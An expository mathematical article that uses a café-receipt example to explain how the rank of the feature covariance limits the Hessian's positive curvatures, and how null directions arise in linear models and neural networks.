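# Zero-curvature directions in over-parameterised models: how the rank of the feature covariance limits what data can determine

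## Features, loss and curvature

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Training searches for parameter values that bring the formula's output close to known answers. When a model has more parameters than those answers can determine, some changes to the parameters leave every output on the training data unchanged. The direction of such a change is called a zero-curvature direction, or *null direction*. In the simplest models, null directions exist because n equations cannot determine more than n unknowns. Neural networks have them too, locally and with qualifications. Null directions affect which of many equally good fits a training procedure reaches and how the trained model behaves on new data. They also raise the question of whether someone could safely alter a finished model along them. The subject rests on a few definitions and the identity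 between the covariance of a model's features and the curvature of its loss.

### Linear models and squared loss

Suppose a café does not display its prices, and a customer tries to work them out from a pile of old receipts. Each receipt lists how many of each item someone bought, and the total. The unknown prices are the parameters, written θ₁ to θ_p for a café with p items. Each receipt is one *example*. The quantities on it form the example's *feature vector* φ, a list of p numbers, and the total is the answer y that the model should reproduce. The predicted total is each quantity times its price, added up:

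φ·θ = φ₁θ₁ + φ₂θ₂ + … + φ_pθ_p

Any model of this form is a *linear model*. For n receipts, the feature vectors are the rows of an n × p feature matrix Φ, and Φθ is the list of all n predictions. A fixed service charge can be included as one more parameter, whose feature equals 1 on every receipt. Grosse's *A Toy Model*, lecture notes for a 2021 course on the training of neural networks, handles constant terms this way and works through most of the algebra that follows.

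The *squared loss* measures how badly a set of prices fits the receipts:

L(θ) = (1/2n) ∑ᵢ (φᵢ·θ − yᵢ)²

The loss is zero when every predicted total is right and positive otherwise. (The ½ is there only to cancel a 2 later.) The *gradient* of the loss, ∇L, is the list of its p first derivatives, one per parameter, and it points in the direction of fastest increase. *Gradient descent* starts from a guess and repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, replacing θ with θ − η∇L, where the learning rate η sets the step size.

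Suppose a single receipt lists one coffee and one bun, with a total of £2. If both estimated prices start at zero, the predicted total is £2 too low and the gradient is (−2, −2). A gradient step with learning rate η = 0.1 raises both prices to £0.20. The predicted total rises to £0.40, and the loss falls from 2 to 1.28.

### Differentiating twice

The first derivative of the loss with respect to one price θ_j is the average, over receipts, of the prediction error times the quantity of item j. For all the prices together:

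∇L = (1/n) Φᵀ(Φθ − y)

Differentiate once more, this time with respect to θ_k. The prediction error on receipt i changes at the rate φᵢₖ, so the second derivative is the average of φᵢⱼφᵢₖ. The p-by-p table of all these second derivatives is the *Hessian*, and here it equals

C = ΦᵀΦ/n

which is the empirical feature covariance. The identity is an old one in the study of neural networks. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla, in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, derived it for a single linear unit and used it to work out how long such a unit takes to learn. Conventions differ over the factor 1/n. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022), for example, the Hessian of the squared loss is the feature matrix times its transpose with no division by n, plus a term for regularisation. Dropping the factor multiplies every curvature by n and changes nothing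 about which curvatures are zero.

Neither θ nor y appears in C, so the loss has the same curvature everywhere, and this curvature can be computed from the quantities on the receipts without the totals. The totals determine where the bottom of the loss surface lies but don't affect the surface's shape, which depends only on the features.

*Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) explains the diagonal entries of C for a linear regression. Shifting one weight by δ raises the loss by ½δ² times the corresponding diagonal entry, which is the mean square of that weight's input. If the weights are prices and the inputs are the quantities people buy, an error in the price of something bought by the dozen raises the loss a lot, while an error in the price of something nobody buys has no effect. The off-diagonal entries record which items people buy together, and they affect the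 loss when two prices change at once.

For a general direction, let v be a vector of length 1 and move the prices a distance t along it. The prediction on receipt i changes by t(φᵢ·v). The curvature of the loss along v is

vᵀCv = (1/n) ∑ᵢ (φᵢ·v)²

The curvature along v is the mean squared change in the training predictions per unit of movement in that direction. An average of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so if the curvature is zero, no training prediction changes, however far the parameters move along v.

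The squared loss of a linear model is constant along any zero-curvature direction v. This is not true of functions in general, since a function with a constant nonzero slope also has zero curvature. For the squared loss, the slope along v is the average of each prediction error times φᵢ·v, and every φᵢ·v is zero. Grosse reaches the same conclusion by noting that a constant nonzero slope would eventually take the loss below zero, but a sum of squares cannot be negative.

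### The valley

With two parameters the loss is a surface over a plane, and one can picture it. For the receipt with one coffee and one bun it is

L = ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)²

The loss surface is a straight valley. Its floor is the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 2, which passes through (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0.5, 1.5), and the loss is zero everywhere on it. From any point on this line, raising both prices together increases the loss steeply. Raising the price of the coffee and lowering the price of the bun by the same amount, however large, keeps the loss at zero.

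All four entries of the matrix C equal 1. Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (2, 2), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0, 0). A vector that a matrix only rescales is an *eigenvector* of the matrix, and the scaling factor is its *eigenvalue*, λ. The crossing direction, (1, 1), therefore has eigenvalue 2, and the floor direction, (1, −1), has eigenvalue 0. If v is an eigenvector of length 1, then vᵀCv = λ, so the eigenvalue is the curvature along v. *The Goldilocks zone* (2018), a study of the loss surfaces of neural networks, calls the eigenvectors of a Hessian principal directions and the eigenvalues principal curvatures.

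A symmetric p-by-p matrix such as C always has p eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Using them as axes takes the loss apart into separate pieces. If u_j is the distance from a minimum along the j-th eigenvector, then

L = L_min + ½(λ₁u₁² + λ₂u₂² + … + λ_pu_p²)

where L_min is the lowest loss the model can reach. Directions with positive λ are the constrained directions. Those with λ = 0 drop out of the sum altogether. They and all their combinations make up the *null space* of C. The *rank* of C is the number of positive eigenvalues, which is also the number of independent directions among the feature vectors, and rank plus dimension of the null space always comes to p. For the single receipt the rank is 1 and the null space is a line. With more parameters the floor of the valley can itself have many dimensions, but the rank can never exceed the number of examples.

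Adding any vector from the null space of C to a parameter setting with the lowest loss gives another such setting, and all the lowest-loss settings can be reached this way from any one of them. Le Cun and colleagues noted that there is only one such setting when C has full rank, and more than one otherwise, because full rank leaves no null directions.

A null direction is usually a mixture of many parameters, each of which affects the output, so finding one does not by itself identify a parameter that can be deleted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses the single condition x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, which could represent one coffee and two buns costing £1 in total. Here the null direction is (2, −1). Prices of (1/5, 2/5) satisfy the condition, and so do prices of (0, 1/2), where the coffee is free. Neither price is unused, because changing either one alone changes the total.

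Statisticians normally subtract each feature's mean before computing a covariance, but C is computed without this step. Suppose every receipt lists exactly three coffees and a varying number of buns. The coffee count has zero variance, but its diagonal entry in C is 9, and the receipts do determine the price of a coffee. If the model also includes an unknown fixed service charge, raising the coffee price by £1 and cutting the charge by £3 leaves every total unchanged, so this combination is a null direction. Grosse writes out the matrix for a model with such a constant term. The block for the other parameters is the centred covariance plus the products of the features' means. The constant's row and column contain the means, with a 1 where they meet. If the constant can readjust after each change to the other parameters, the remaining curvature for those parameters is the centred covariance.

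Nonzero feature means can also make one eigenvalue much larger than the rest. For N independent features with mean m and variance v, Le Cun and colleagues found that with unlimited data one eigenvalue equals Nm² + v and the others equal v. With a hundred features of mean 1 and variance 1, one direction has curvature 101 and the other ninety-nine have curvature 1.

### What "determined by the data" means

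The receipt for £2 determines the sum of the two prices but not their difference, so it determines neither price individually. In general, the data determine a combination c·θ if it has the same value at every setting of lowest loss. Those settings differ by null vectors, so c·v must be 0 for every null vector v, which is true exactly when c is a weighted sum of the feature vectors in the training set. Statisticians call such a combination *estimable*, and the course notes *Gauss-Markov Theory* define it in this way, as a combination whose coefficients lie in the row space of the feature matrix. The receipt's only feature vector is (1, 1), so the sum of the prices is estimable, but the price of the coffee alone is not, because its coefficients (1, 0) are not a multiple of (1, 1).

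More examples help only when they add a new direction. If one receipt gives the total for a coffee and a bun, a second for two coffees and two buns adds nothing, but a receipt for a coffee alone determines both prices. In some models, no possible example can add the missing direction. *Phenotypic variations in persistence and infectivity* (Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2019), a study of how much disease-surveillance data can reveal about pathogens, illustrates this with the line y = (m₁ + m₂)x + b. Because x multiplies both m₁ and m₂, measuring more points on the line can determine their sum but never their separate values. An independent measurement of m₁ would then determine m₂.

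A standard experimental design also has a zero-curvature direction. *Gauss-Markov Theory* describes twelve observations in three groups of four, with one parameter for the overall level and one for each group's departure from it. Although there are three times as many observations as parameters, raising the overall level by 1 and lowering all three departures by 1 changes no prediction. The difference between two groups is estimable, but the overall level is not. Another set of course notes, *Estimation and Inference with Non-full-rank Models*, lists the usual remedies: rewriting the model with fewer parameters, imposing a side condition such as departures that sum to zero, or reporting only estimable combinations. A side condition produces a single answer, but the analyst supplied part of it. In larger models, too, something other than the data often selects one point along the null directions.

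A value that the data determine can still be wrong, and small errors in the data can change it a lot. If a receipt is for a tenth of a kilo of coffee beans, the curvature for the price per kilo is 0.01, and a mistake of 5 pence in the total becomes a mistake of 50 pence in the price. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, derived the general rule for a linear model trained by gradient descent on noisy answers. If the noise has variance σ², the expected squared error it causes after long training is σ²/(nλ) along each eigenvector with positive λ, so the fitted value reflects more noise as the curvature gets smaller. Brouwer and colleagues draw a related distinction between structural identifiability, which means that the model and the kind of data permit an answer at all, and practical identifiability, which means that a real data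 set is good enough to give one. A direction with tiny positive curvature is structurally identifiable but may not be practically identifiable. Whether such a near-null direction counts as determined by the data depends on a threshold that someone has to choose.

### Where features come from

The derivation holds wherever the numbers in φ come from. They may be raw inputs, such as quantities on a receipt or pixel brightnesses in an image, or fixed functions of the inputs. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (Antorán Cabiscol, 2024) compares the features (1, x), which can produce only straight lines, with 500 cosines of x at random frequencies, which can produce elaborate curves. Both are linear models because the output is linear in the parameters, whether or not it is linear in x. The cosine model needs many more observations to determine its parameters.

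Features can also come from inside a neural network. A network passes its input through successive layers of simple units, and the outputs of a layer's units are called its activations. Advani and Saxe study a two-layer network whose first-layer parameters are random and stay fixed. Training changes only the second layer, whose output is a weighted sum of the first layer's activations. For the second layer, these activations are the features and their covariance is the Hessian, so everything above holds exactly. If the first layer is also trained, the features change during training and the identity no longer applies as it stands. The derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters can then replace φ.

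## Why n examples constrain at most n directions

In a linear model, n examples can give positive curvature to at most n directions. A model with p > n parameters therefore has at least p − n null directions. Two short proofs follow, both illustrated with a slightly larger version of the café example.

### Two receipts and three prices

The café now sells coffee, buns and juice. One receipt lists a coffee and a juice, for £2. Another lists a bun and a juice, for £3. The feature vectors are φ₁ = (1, 0, 1) and φ₂ = (0, 1, 1), so n = 2 and p = 3. The prices that generated the totals are £1, £2 and £1, or θ = (1, 2, 1), but the customer doesn't know them. The customer has only two equations:

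θ₁ + θ₃ = 2 and θ₂ + θ₃ = 3

Any guess for the price of juice fixes the other two prices. Raising the coffee and the bun by £1 each and lowering the juice by £1 changes neither total, so (1, 1, −1) is a null direction.

### One matrix per example

The empirical feature covariance is an average with one term for each example:

C = (1/n)(φ₁φ₁ᵀ + φ₂φ₂ᵀ + … + φₙφₙᵀ)

Multiplying a vector v by φᵢφᵢᵀ gives (φᵢ·v)φᵢ, which is a multiple of φᵢ, so each term of C has rank at most one. Cv is therefore a weighted sum of the n feature vectors. These sums span at most n dimensions, so the rank of C is at most n.

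The exact rank of C equals the rank of Φ, because the two matrices have the same null space. If Φv = 0, then Cv = ΦᵀΦv/n = 0. In the other direction, if Cv = 0, then vᵀCv = |Φv|²/n is also zero, and only the zero vector has length zero, so Φv = 0. Both matrices have p columns, and for each of them the rank and the dimension of the null space add up to p. Therefore

rank C = rank Φ ≤ min(n, p)

and the null space of C has dimension at least p − n. Geometrically, a null direction is one at right angles to every feature vector in the training set. Each example imposes one such condition, and n conditions on p numbers leave at least p − n degrees of freedom.

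### The matrix of overlaps between examples

The second proof uses the n-by-n matrix ΦΦᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product φᵢ·φⱼ. Mathematicians call this a *Gram matrix*. Suppose u is one of its eigenvectors, with a nonzero eigenvalue μ. Then

ΦᵀΦ(Φᵀu) = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀu) = μ(Φᵀu)

so Φᵀu is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue μ/n. It can't be the zero vector, because multiplying it by Φ gives μu. Eigenvectors u at right angles to each other give vectors Φᵀu at right angles to each other, and the same argument works in reverse. The nonzero eigenvalues of C are therefore exactly those of ΦΦᵀ/n, with the same multiplicities. An n-by-n matrix has only n eigenvalues, so C has at most n nonzero ones.

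For the two receipts, ΦΦᵀ has 2s on the diagonal, because each receipt lists two items, and 1s off it, because the receipts share the juice. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 3 and 1. Dividing by n = 2 gives the curvatures, and multiplying by Φᵀ gives the directions in the space of prices:

| Direction (coffee, bun, juice) | Curvature |
| --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 2) | 3/2 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 1/2 |
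| (1, 1, −1) | 0 |

Dangel, Tatzel and Hennig (2021), in *ViViT*, prove the same correspondence with determinants. When p is at least n, their argument gives

det(ΦᵀΦ − μI) = (−μ)^(p−n) det(ΦΦᵀ − μI)

where I is the identity matrix of the appropriate size. The eigenvalues are the values of μ that make the left side zero, and the factor (−μ)^(p−n) supplies p − n of them at μ = 0. Their interest is practical. One of their test cases is an image classifier with 895,210 parameters and ten outputs. The matrix that plays the part of C in this network has about 800 billion entries, but for a batch of 128 images the Gram matrix is only 1,280 by 1,280. With the small matrix, they computed several leading eigenvalues and eigenvectors faster than they could with a standard iterative method.

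The Gram matrix also gives the shortest exact fit. The formula for this minimum-norm solution is Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y, provided the feature vectors are independent. For the two receipts it gives (1/3, 4/3, 5/3), or about £0.33, £1.33 and £1.67. Every other exact fit has the form

(1/3, 4/3, 5/3) + t(1, 1, −1)

with squared length 14/3 + 3t². The prices that generated the data, (1, 2, 1), are the fit with t = 2/3 and have squared length 6. The training loss is zero at both settings, so it gives no reason to prefer the true prices to the shortest ones.

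### When the count is different

The rank of Φ is the number of linearly independent feature vectors, which may be smaller than n. Adding a second copy of the coffee-and-juice receipt leaves the rank at 2 and the null direction at (1, 1, −1). It changes the nonzero curvatures from 1.5 and 0.5 to about 1.58 and 0.42, because the average now gives that receipt twice the weight of the other. A receipt for a coffee, a bun and two juices also leaves the rank at 2, because its feature vector is φ₁ + φ₂. Every price list that fits the first two receipts gives it a total of £5.

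If C is computed after subtracting the average feature vector, its rank is at most n − 1, because the deviations add up to zero and any one of them is minus the sum of the others. The tutorial *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2019) gives the extreme case: a single data point becomes zero after centring, so the rank is zero. In the main example the deviations are (½, −½, 0) and (−½, ½, 0), so only one direction has positive variance. If the model also fits a constant term, such as an unknown service charge, the curvature for the prices is the centred covariance, so the constant in effect uses up one example.

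Centring lowers the rank by at most one, because the original vectors all lie in the span of the centred vectors and the mean, and the mean can add only one dimension. *Addendum on data driven regularization by projection* (Hanke and Scherzer, 2025) shows that if the original vectors have rank r, the centred ones have rank between r − 1 and the smaller of r and n − 1. In the paper's example, x₁ = (1, 0, 0), x₂ = (0, 1, 0) and x₃ = 5x₂ − 4x₁ lie on a straight line that does not pass through the origin, so the rank is 2 before centring and 1 after.

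If the model predicts k numbers for each example, Φ has a row for each output of each example, so n examples constrain at most nk directions. Suppose the receipts also show total calories. There are now six parameters, a price and a calorie count for each item, and two receipts give four equations. The two remaining null directions are (1, 1, −1) in the prices and the same combination in the calories.

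The bound nk can be far above the true rank. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) shows that in networks whose layers are all linear, the part of the curvature that comes from first derivatives of the outputs has rank at most k times the rank of the uncentred covariance of the inputs. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels each and ten outputs, nk is 600,000, but the rank of that part is at most 7,840.

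**Classification.** A classifier usually computes a score, called a logit, for each of k classes. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on k − 1 differences between scores. The usual loss is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

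If the scores for one example move in the direction u = (u₁, …, u_k), the curvature of its loss is

∑ p_c u_c² − (∑ p_c u_c)²

where p_c is the current probability of class c. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) identifies this expression as a variance: the variance of u_c when class c comes up with probability p_c. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so the variance vanishes only if every u_c is the same. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) reaches the corresponding conclusion from the matrix of second derivatives, which gives zero when it multiplies a vector of ones. Each example therefore contributes at most k − 1 constraints, and n examples contribute at most n(k − 1). Dangel and colleagues trained their classifier with cross-entropy, so at most 1,152 of the 1,280 eigenvalues of its Gram matrix can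 be nonzero.

Under cross-entropy, the curvature of a linear model depends on the parameters through the predicted probabilities, whereas under squared loss it doesn't depend on the parameters. With two classes, the curvature along (1, −1)/√2 is 0.5 when the probabilities are equal and about 0.02 when one of them is 99%. A classifier that assigns probabilities close to 0 or 1 can therefore have very little curvature in directions that still count towards the rank.

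### How large the nonzero curvatures are

The rank bound limits how many curvatures are positive but does not determine their size. Suppose the café sells juice by volume, and a third receipt lists a coffee, a bun and 1.9 glasses of juice. Its feature vector is independent of the first two, so the rank rises to 3 and the null direction disappears. But moving the prices by (1, 1, −1) changes the third total by only 10 pence, and the curvature in that direction is about 0.001. As with the tenth of a kilo of coffee beans, a small mistake in the total becomes a much larger one in the prices.

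Hanke and Scherzer give a worst-case bound for this kind of error. They reconstruct an unknown linear map from pairs of inputs and outputs, where each output may be wrong by up to δ. Along an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ, the error in the map is at most 2δ/√λ. This bound grows without limit as the examples approach linear dependence, so they suggest discarding the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

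Random features show what to expect when nobody has arranged the data. Let every entry of Φ be an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and let n and p grow while their ratio stays fixed. The *Marchenko–Pastur law* then gives the whole distribution of the eigenvalues of C. If p > n, a fraction 1 − n/p of them are exactly zero. The rest lie between

λ₋ = (√(p/n) − 1)² and λ₊ = (√(p/n) + 1)²

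with density √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2π(p/n)λ). Advani and Saxe use the same law with features of variance 1/p and no division by n, which multiplies all the eigenvalues by n/p.

| p/n | Exact zeros | Lower edge of the rest | Upper edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | none | 0.09 | 2.9 |
| 1 | none | 0 | 4 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 0.002 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 75% | 1 | 9 |
| 100 | 99% | 81 | 121 |

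The fraction of exact zeros is the smallest that the rank bound allows, because random feature vectors are almost never linearly dependent. The lower edge of the nonzero eigenvalues falls to zero as p approaches n, then rises as p grows past n. At p = n, the density of eigenvalues grows without limit near zero, and about 6% of them are below 0.01. A model with 1,000 parameters and 1,000 random examples would typically have no null directions, but more than 60 directions with curvature below 0.01.

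When p is close to n, some nonzero curvatures are close to zero because the feature vectors are nearly linearly dependent. A random feature vector has squared length of about p, and the part of the last vector at right angles to the other n − 1 has squared length p − n + 1 on average. When p = n = 1,000, that is 1 out of about 1,000, so the last vector is nearly a linear combination of the others. The resulting small curvatures slow training and can make predictions on new data much worse. When p is much larger than n, random vectors are almost at right angles to one another, so the Gram matrix is close to p times the identity and all the nonzero curvatures are close to p/n. They are then far enough from zero that there are few cases where it is unclear whether a curvature is exactly zero.

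The law assumes independent features, but a similar pattern appears without them. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, analyse a simplified attention layer, the component that language models use to combine information from different positions in a text. Each training example is a whole prompt containing its own small regression problem, and the layer's prediction is linear in its D² trainable weights. The corresponding features are products of random quantities, so they are uncorrelated but not independent. With D = 100, the measured eigenvalues followed the Marchenko–Pastur curve. With P prompts, where P is less than D², exactly D² − P eigenvalues were zero. At P = D² the smallest nonzero eigenvalue was about 10⁻⁷. (Eigenvalues in this model are small in general, averaging about 10⁻³ when D = 10.)

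Features from real images show the dip as well. In *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and, separately, on 1,000 images of clothing. They varied the number of hidden units and measured the smallest positive eigenvalue of the covariance of the hidden activations. It was lowest at around 1,000 units, where the number of features matched the number of images, and the dip persisted as training changed the features. A narrow layer before the last one made the smallest eigenvalues even smaller. They also prove a lower bound on the smallest positive eigenvalue for finite n and p. The bound's constants are so large that for p > n it is positive only when p is several hundred times n, so the measurements are better evidence for the behaviour near p = n.

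In these formulas, p is the number of features that enter the prediction independently, which may be much smaller than the number of adjustable weights. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained a two-layer linear network with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units. The network had 20,100 weights, but the critical sample size was 200 because the two layers together can represent only a linear function of the 200 inputs.

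### Missing data and useless features

In the Marchenko–Pastur setting, the population covariance Σ is the identity matrix, so every direction has population curvature 1 and no feature is redundant. But with p = 4n, three quarters of the eigenvalues of C are zero and the rest lie between 1 and 9. The zeros come entirely from the shortage of examples. Advani and Saxe describe the null directions as directions in which "no examples lie".

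The café example shows why we cannot tell from C alone what causes a null direction. Suppose each customer buys each of the three items with probability ½, independently of the others. Then Σ has eigenvalues 1, ¼ and ¼. It has curvature 1/3 along (1, 1, −1), where C has zero curvature. Adding a receipt for one of each item would determine all three prices.

Suppose instead that the café serves one juice with every coffee and every bun, and never sells juice separately. The number of juices always equals the number of coffees plus the number of buns, so (1, 1, −1) is a null direction of Σ too, and no number of receipts will determine the three prices. The customer's two receipts could have come from either café. Juice is not a useless feature in the ordinary sense, since it appears on both receipts and contributes to both totals.

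If Σ has zero curvature along v, then with probability one φ·v is zero for every sampled example, so C has zero curvature along v too. The rank of C therefore cannot exceed the rank of Σ, except with probability zero. When n is smaller than the rank of Σ, C also has zero curvature along some directions where Σ does not.

How far C can differ from Σ depends on how the variation is spread over directions. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) measures this spread by the *effective rank* of Σ, the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest. For feature vectors of bounded length, C and Σ are likely to differ in every direction by at most ε times the largest eigenvalue of Σ once n exceeds a constant times the effective rank times log p, divided by ε². This can happen with n far below p, in which case C still has at least p − n null directions, but the population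 curvature along each is at most ε times the largest eigenvalue of Σ. When the variation is spread evenly, as with the random features above, the effective rank is p and the guarantee requires more examples than parameters.

The condition on length excludes features that are almost always zero and occasionally huge. Suppose one order in 10,000 is for 100 sandwiches and the other orders contain none. The mean square of the sandwich count is 1, the same as for an item that appears once on every receipt. But a sample of 500 receipts has a 95% chance of containing no sandwiches, which would make the sandwich-price direction null in C.

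## From linear models to neural networks

In the café, raising the price of a coffee by 10 pence adds 10 pence to every receipt with one coffee on it, whatever the other prices are. In a neural network, the effect of changing one parameter depends on the current values of the others, because each layer's output is the next layer's input. The counting argument for linear models still applies to small changes in a network's parameters, but it applies to the curvature of the loss only under further conditions. Networks also have null directions that would remain even with unlimited data.

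### The Jacobian in place of the feature matrix

Let f(θ) be the list of all nk numbers that a network with parameters θ outputs on its training set. For a small change δ in the parameters,

f(θ + δ) ≈ f(θ) + Jδ

where J is the Jacobian, the nk-by-p table of the rates at which each output changes with each parameter. In a linear model J is the feature matrix Φ, and the formula is exact for changes of any size. In a network J itself changes as the parameters move, so it describes only the neighbourhood of the current θ.

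J has nk rows, so by the same argument as for Φ, at least p − nk independent directions satisfy Jδ = 0. Moving along these directions changes no training output to first order. There are more of them when the rows of J are linearly dependent, which can happen in a network even without duplicate examples. Dependence is more likely when a layer maps two different inputs to the same activations, because the corresponding rows then have the same entries for every parameter in the later layers.

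The smallest useful example has two parameters, a and b, and outputs their product. It is a network with a constant input of 1, one hidden unit and no nonlinearity. A single training example has the target 1, so the loss is

L = ½(ab − 1)²

The Jacobian J is the single row (b, a), because a small increase in a changes the output by b times as much, and a small increase in b changes it by a times as much. The null direction of J is (a, −b). At (a, b) = (2, ½), for instance, raising a by 1% and lowering b by 1% leaves the product ab almost unchanged.

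### Two parts of the Hessian

Take a network with one output and write eᵢ = fᵢ(θ) − yᵢ for its error on example i. The gradient of the squared loss is the average of eᵢ∇fᵢ. Both factors depend on θ, so differentiating again gives two terms:

H = (1/n) ∑ᵢ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + (1/n) ∑ᵢ eᵢ∇²fᵢ

The first term is the Gauss–Newton matrix, G = JᵀJ/n. It has the same form as the feature covariance C, with the gradients ∇fᵢ in place of the feature vectors, so its rank is at most n (nk for a network with k outputs) and it has no negative eigenvalues. The second term multiplies each error by the second derivatives of the corresponding output. The number of examples does not limit its rank in the same way, and it can make the curvature negative. In a linear model this term is zero because the second derivatives of the outputs are zero.

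If the network fits every training example exactly, all the errors are zero and H equals G. The sample bound then holds for the loss itself, so at most nk directions have positive curvature and the rest have none. Before that point the bound can fail, as the two-parameter model shows. Its Gauss–Newton matrix has eigenvalue a² + b² along (b, a) and 0 along (a, −b). The error term has zeros on the diagonal and ab − 1 off the diagonal.

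| (a, b) | Error | Eigenvalues of G | Eigenvalues of H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| (2, ½) | 0 | 4.25 and 0 | 4.25 and 0 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 5 and 0 | 5.85 and −0.85 |
| (0, 0) | −1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1 |

At the origin, one example produces two nonzero curvatures. At (2, 1) the output is too high, and a straight step along (a, −b) slightly lowers the product. This brings the output closer to the target, so the loss curves downwards.

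The error term can also vanish without an exact fit. Suppose two examples share the same input but have targets 0 and 2. No setting fits both, and the best compromise is ab = 1, where the errors are 1 and −1. These errors cancel because they multiply the same second derivatives. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) gives the general condition that the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output must average to zero for each input. The Hessian of the expected loss then equals its Gauss–Newton matrix. The condition is relevant to models that predict text, since the same opening words can have many continuations and no model can be certain of the next word. In a finite training set where each input occurs only once, the cancellation is at best approximate.

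### The set of exact fits

The two-parameter model fits exactly along the hyperbola ab = 1. Its loss surface has a valley like the one for the single receipt, but the floor bends and the walls vary in steepness. The curvature across the floor is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1).

The null direction (a, −b) is tangent to the hyperbola. A straight step of relative size t along it moves the parameters from (a, b) to (a(1 + t), b(1 − t)). Their product becomes 1 − t², and the loss rises from zero to ½t⁴. At t = 0.1 the loss is 0.00005. A step of the same length straight across the valley from (1, 1) raises the loss to 0.022, about 440 times as much. At t = 1 the step has reduced b to zero and the loss is ½, the same as at the origin. The loss can therefore rise along a straight line even if its curvature in that direction is zero at the starting point. To keep the loss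 at zero, the parameters have to follow the hyperbola, for example by multiplying a by s and dividing b by s.

In *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) give a similar example with a circular valley, L = (x² + y² − 1)². At the bottom of the valley, a straight step of length ε along the tangent raises the loss by ε⁴. Further out, the loss is still constant around any circle centred on the origin, but the tangent direction has nonzero curvature. This is because a straight step along the tangent moves slightly outwards, and the loss slopes in that direction.

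Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved that the exact fits of larger networks usually form a smooth surface too. The theorem applies to networks whose outputs are smooth functions of their parameters, trained with squared loss on n distinct inputs, with p greater than nk. The zero-loss set is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension p − nk, though the training answers may first need an arbitrarily small change. At each point of this surface, the Hessian has nk positive and p − nk zero eigenvalues.

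The proof uses Sard's theorem, a general result about smooth maps, to show that for almost every list of training answers, J has full rank nk at every exact fit. The implicit function theorem then implies that the set of fits is a smooth surface whose tangent directions are the null directions of J.

The small change to the answers is sometimes necessary. If the target for ab is 0 instead of 1, the exact fits are the two lines a = 0 and b = 0. They cross at the origin, where J is zero, so the set of exact fits is not a smooth curve there. Changing the target to 0.001 turns the lines into a hyperbola. The set of exact fits can also be empty, since a model such as a² + b² can never output −1. To rule this out, Cooper considers layered networks whose last hidden layer has at least n units. The activation function, which each unit applies to its input, must be zero for negative inputs and increasing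 for positive ones. Cooper projects the inputs onto a line where no two coincide and places one unit's threshold just below each of them. The table of activations is then triangular with no zeros on its diagonal, so some choice of output weights gives every answer exactly.

*The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2020) describes networks with one unit per training example as wider than those used in practice. A narrower network may still fit its data, but this theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem also excludes *ReLU*, a common activation function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, because it has a corner at zero. The theorem does cover a smoothed version with the same flat part.

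Zero curvature can also occur where the network fits badly. With three parameters and the loss ½(abc − 1)², the gradient and all the second derivatives are zero at the origin. The loss there is ½, but raising all three parameters together lowers it. Cooper's 2020 paper identifies families of such parameter settings in networks with at least four layers of weights. With one output, the Hessian at these settings has one positive eigenvalue and p − 1 zero eigenvalues, however many examples there are. Most of these zeros cannot come from a lack of data, and their number does not give the dimension of any set of good fits.

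### Null directions that more data cannot remove

The two-parameter model has p − n = 1, but its null direction would remain even with more data. Suppose the model takes an input x and outputs abx, and the training set contains any number of examples with y = x. Every output depends on a and b only through their product, so the exact fits still form the hyperbola ab = 1. As with m₁ and m₂ in the line y = (m₁ + m₂)x + b, no number of such examples can determine a and b separately.

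Cooper's theorem is compatible with this only because it allows the set of exact fits to be empty. For example, a model with output abcx has three parameters, a, b and c. With two examples, x = y = 1 and x = y = 2, subtracting the number of examples from the number of parameters gives a dimension of 1 for the set of exact fits, but that set is the two-dimensional surface abc = 1. A tiny change to one of the y values makes the examples inconsistent, so no exact fits remain. The theorem's result applies "after an arbitrarily small change" to the answers, but real answers may have the kind of regularity that such a change removes.

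ReLU networks have the same rescaling freedom as the product ab. Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number s multiplies its output by s, so multiplying all of a hidden unit's incoming weights by s and dividing its outgoing weights by s leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. This gives one null direction per hidden unit. Singh and colleagues proved a matching bound for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If the input covariance has full rank and every hidden unit is active on some inputs, the rank of the Hessian at a fully converged minimum is at most p minus the number of hidden units.

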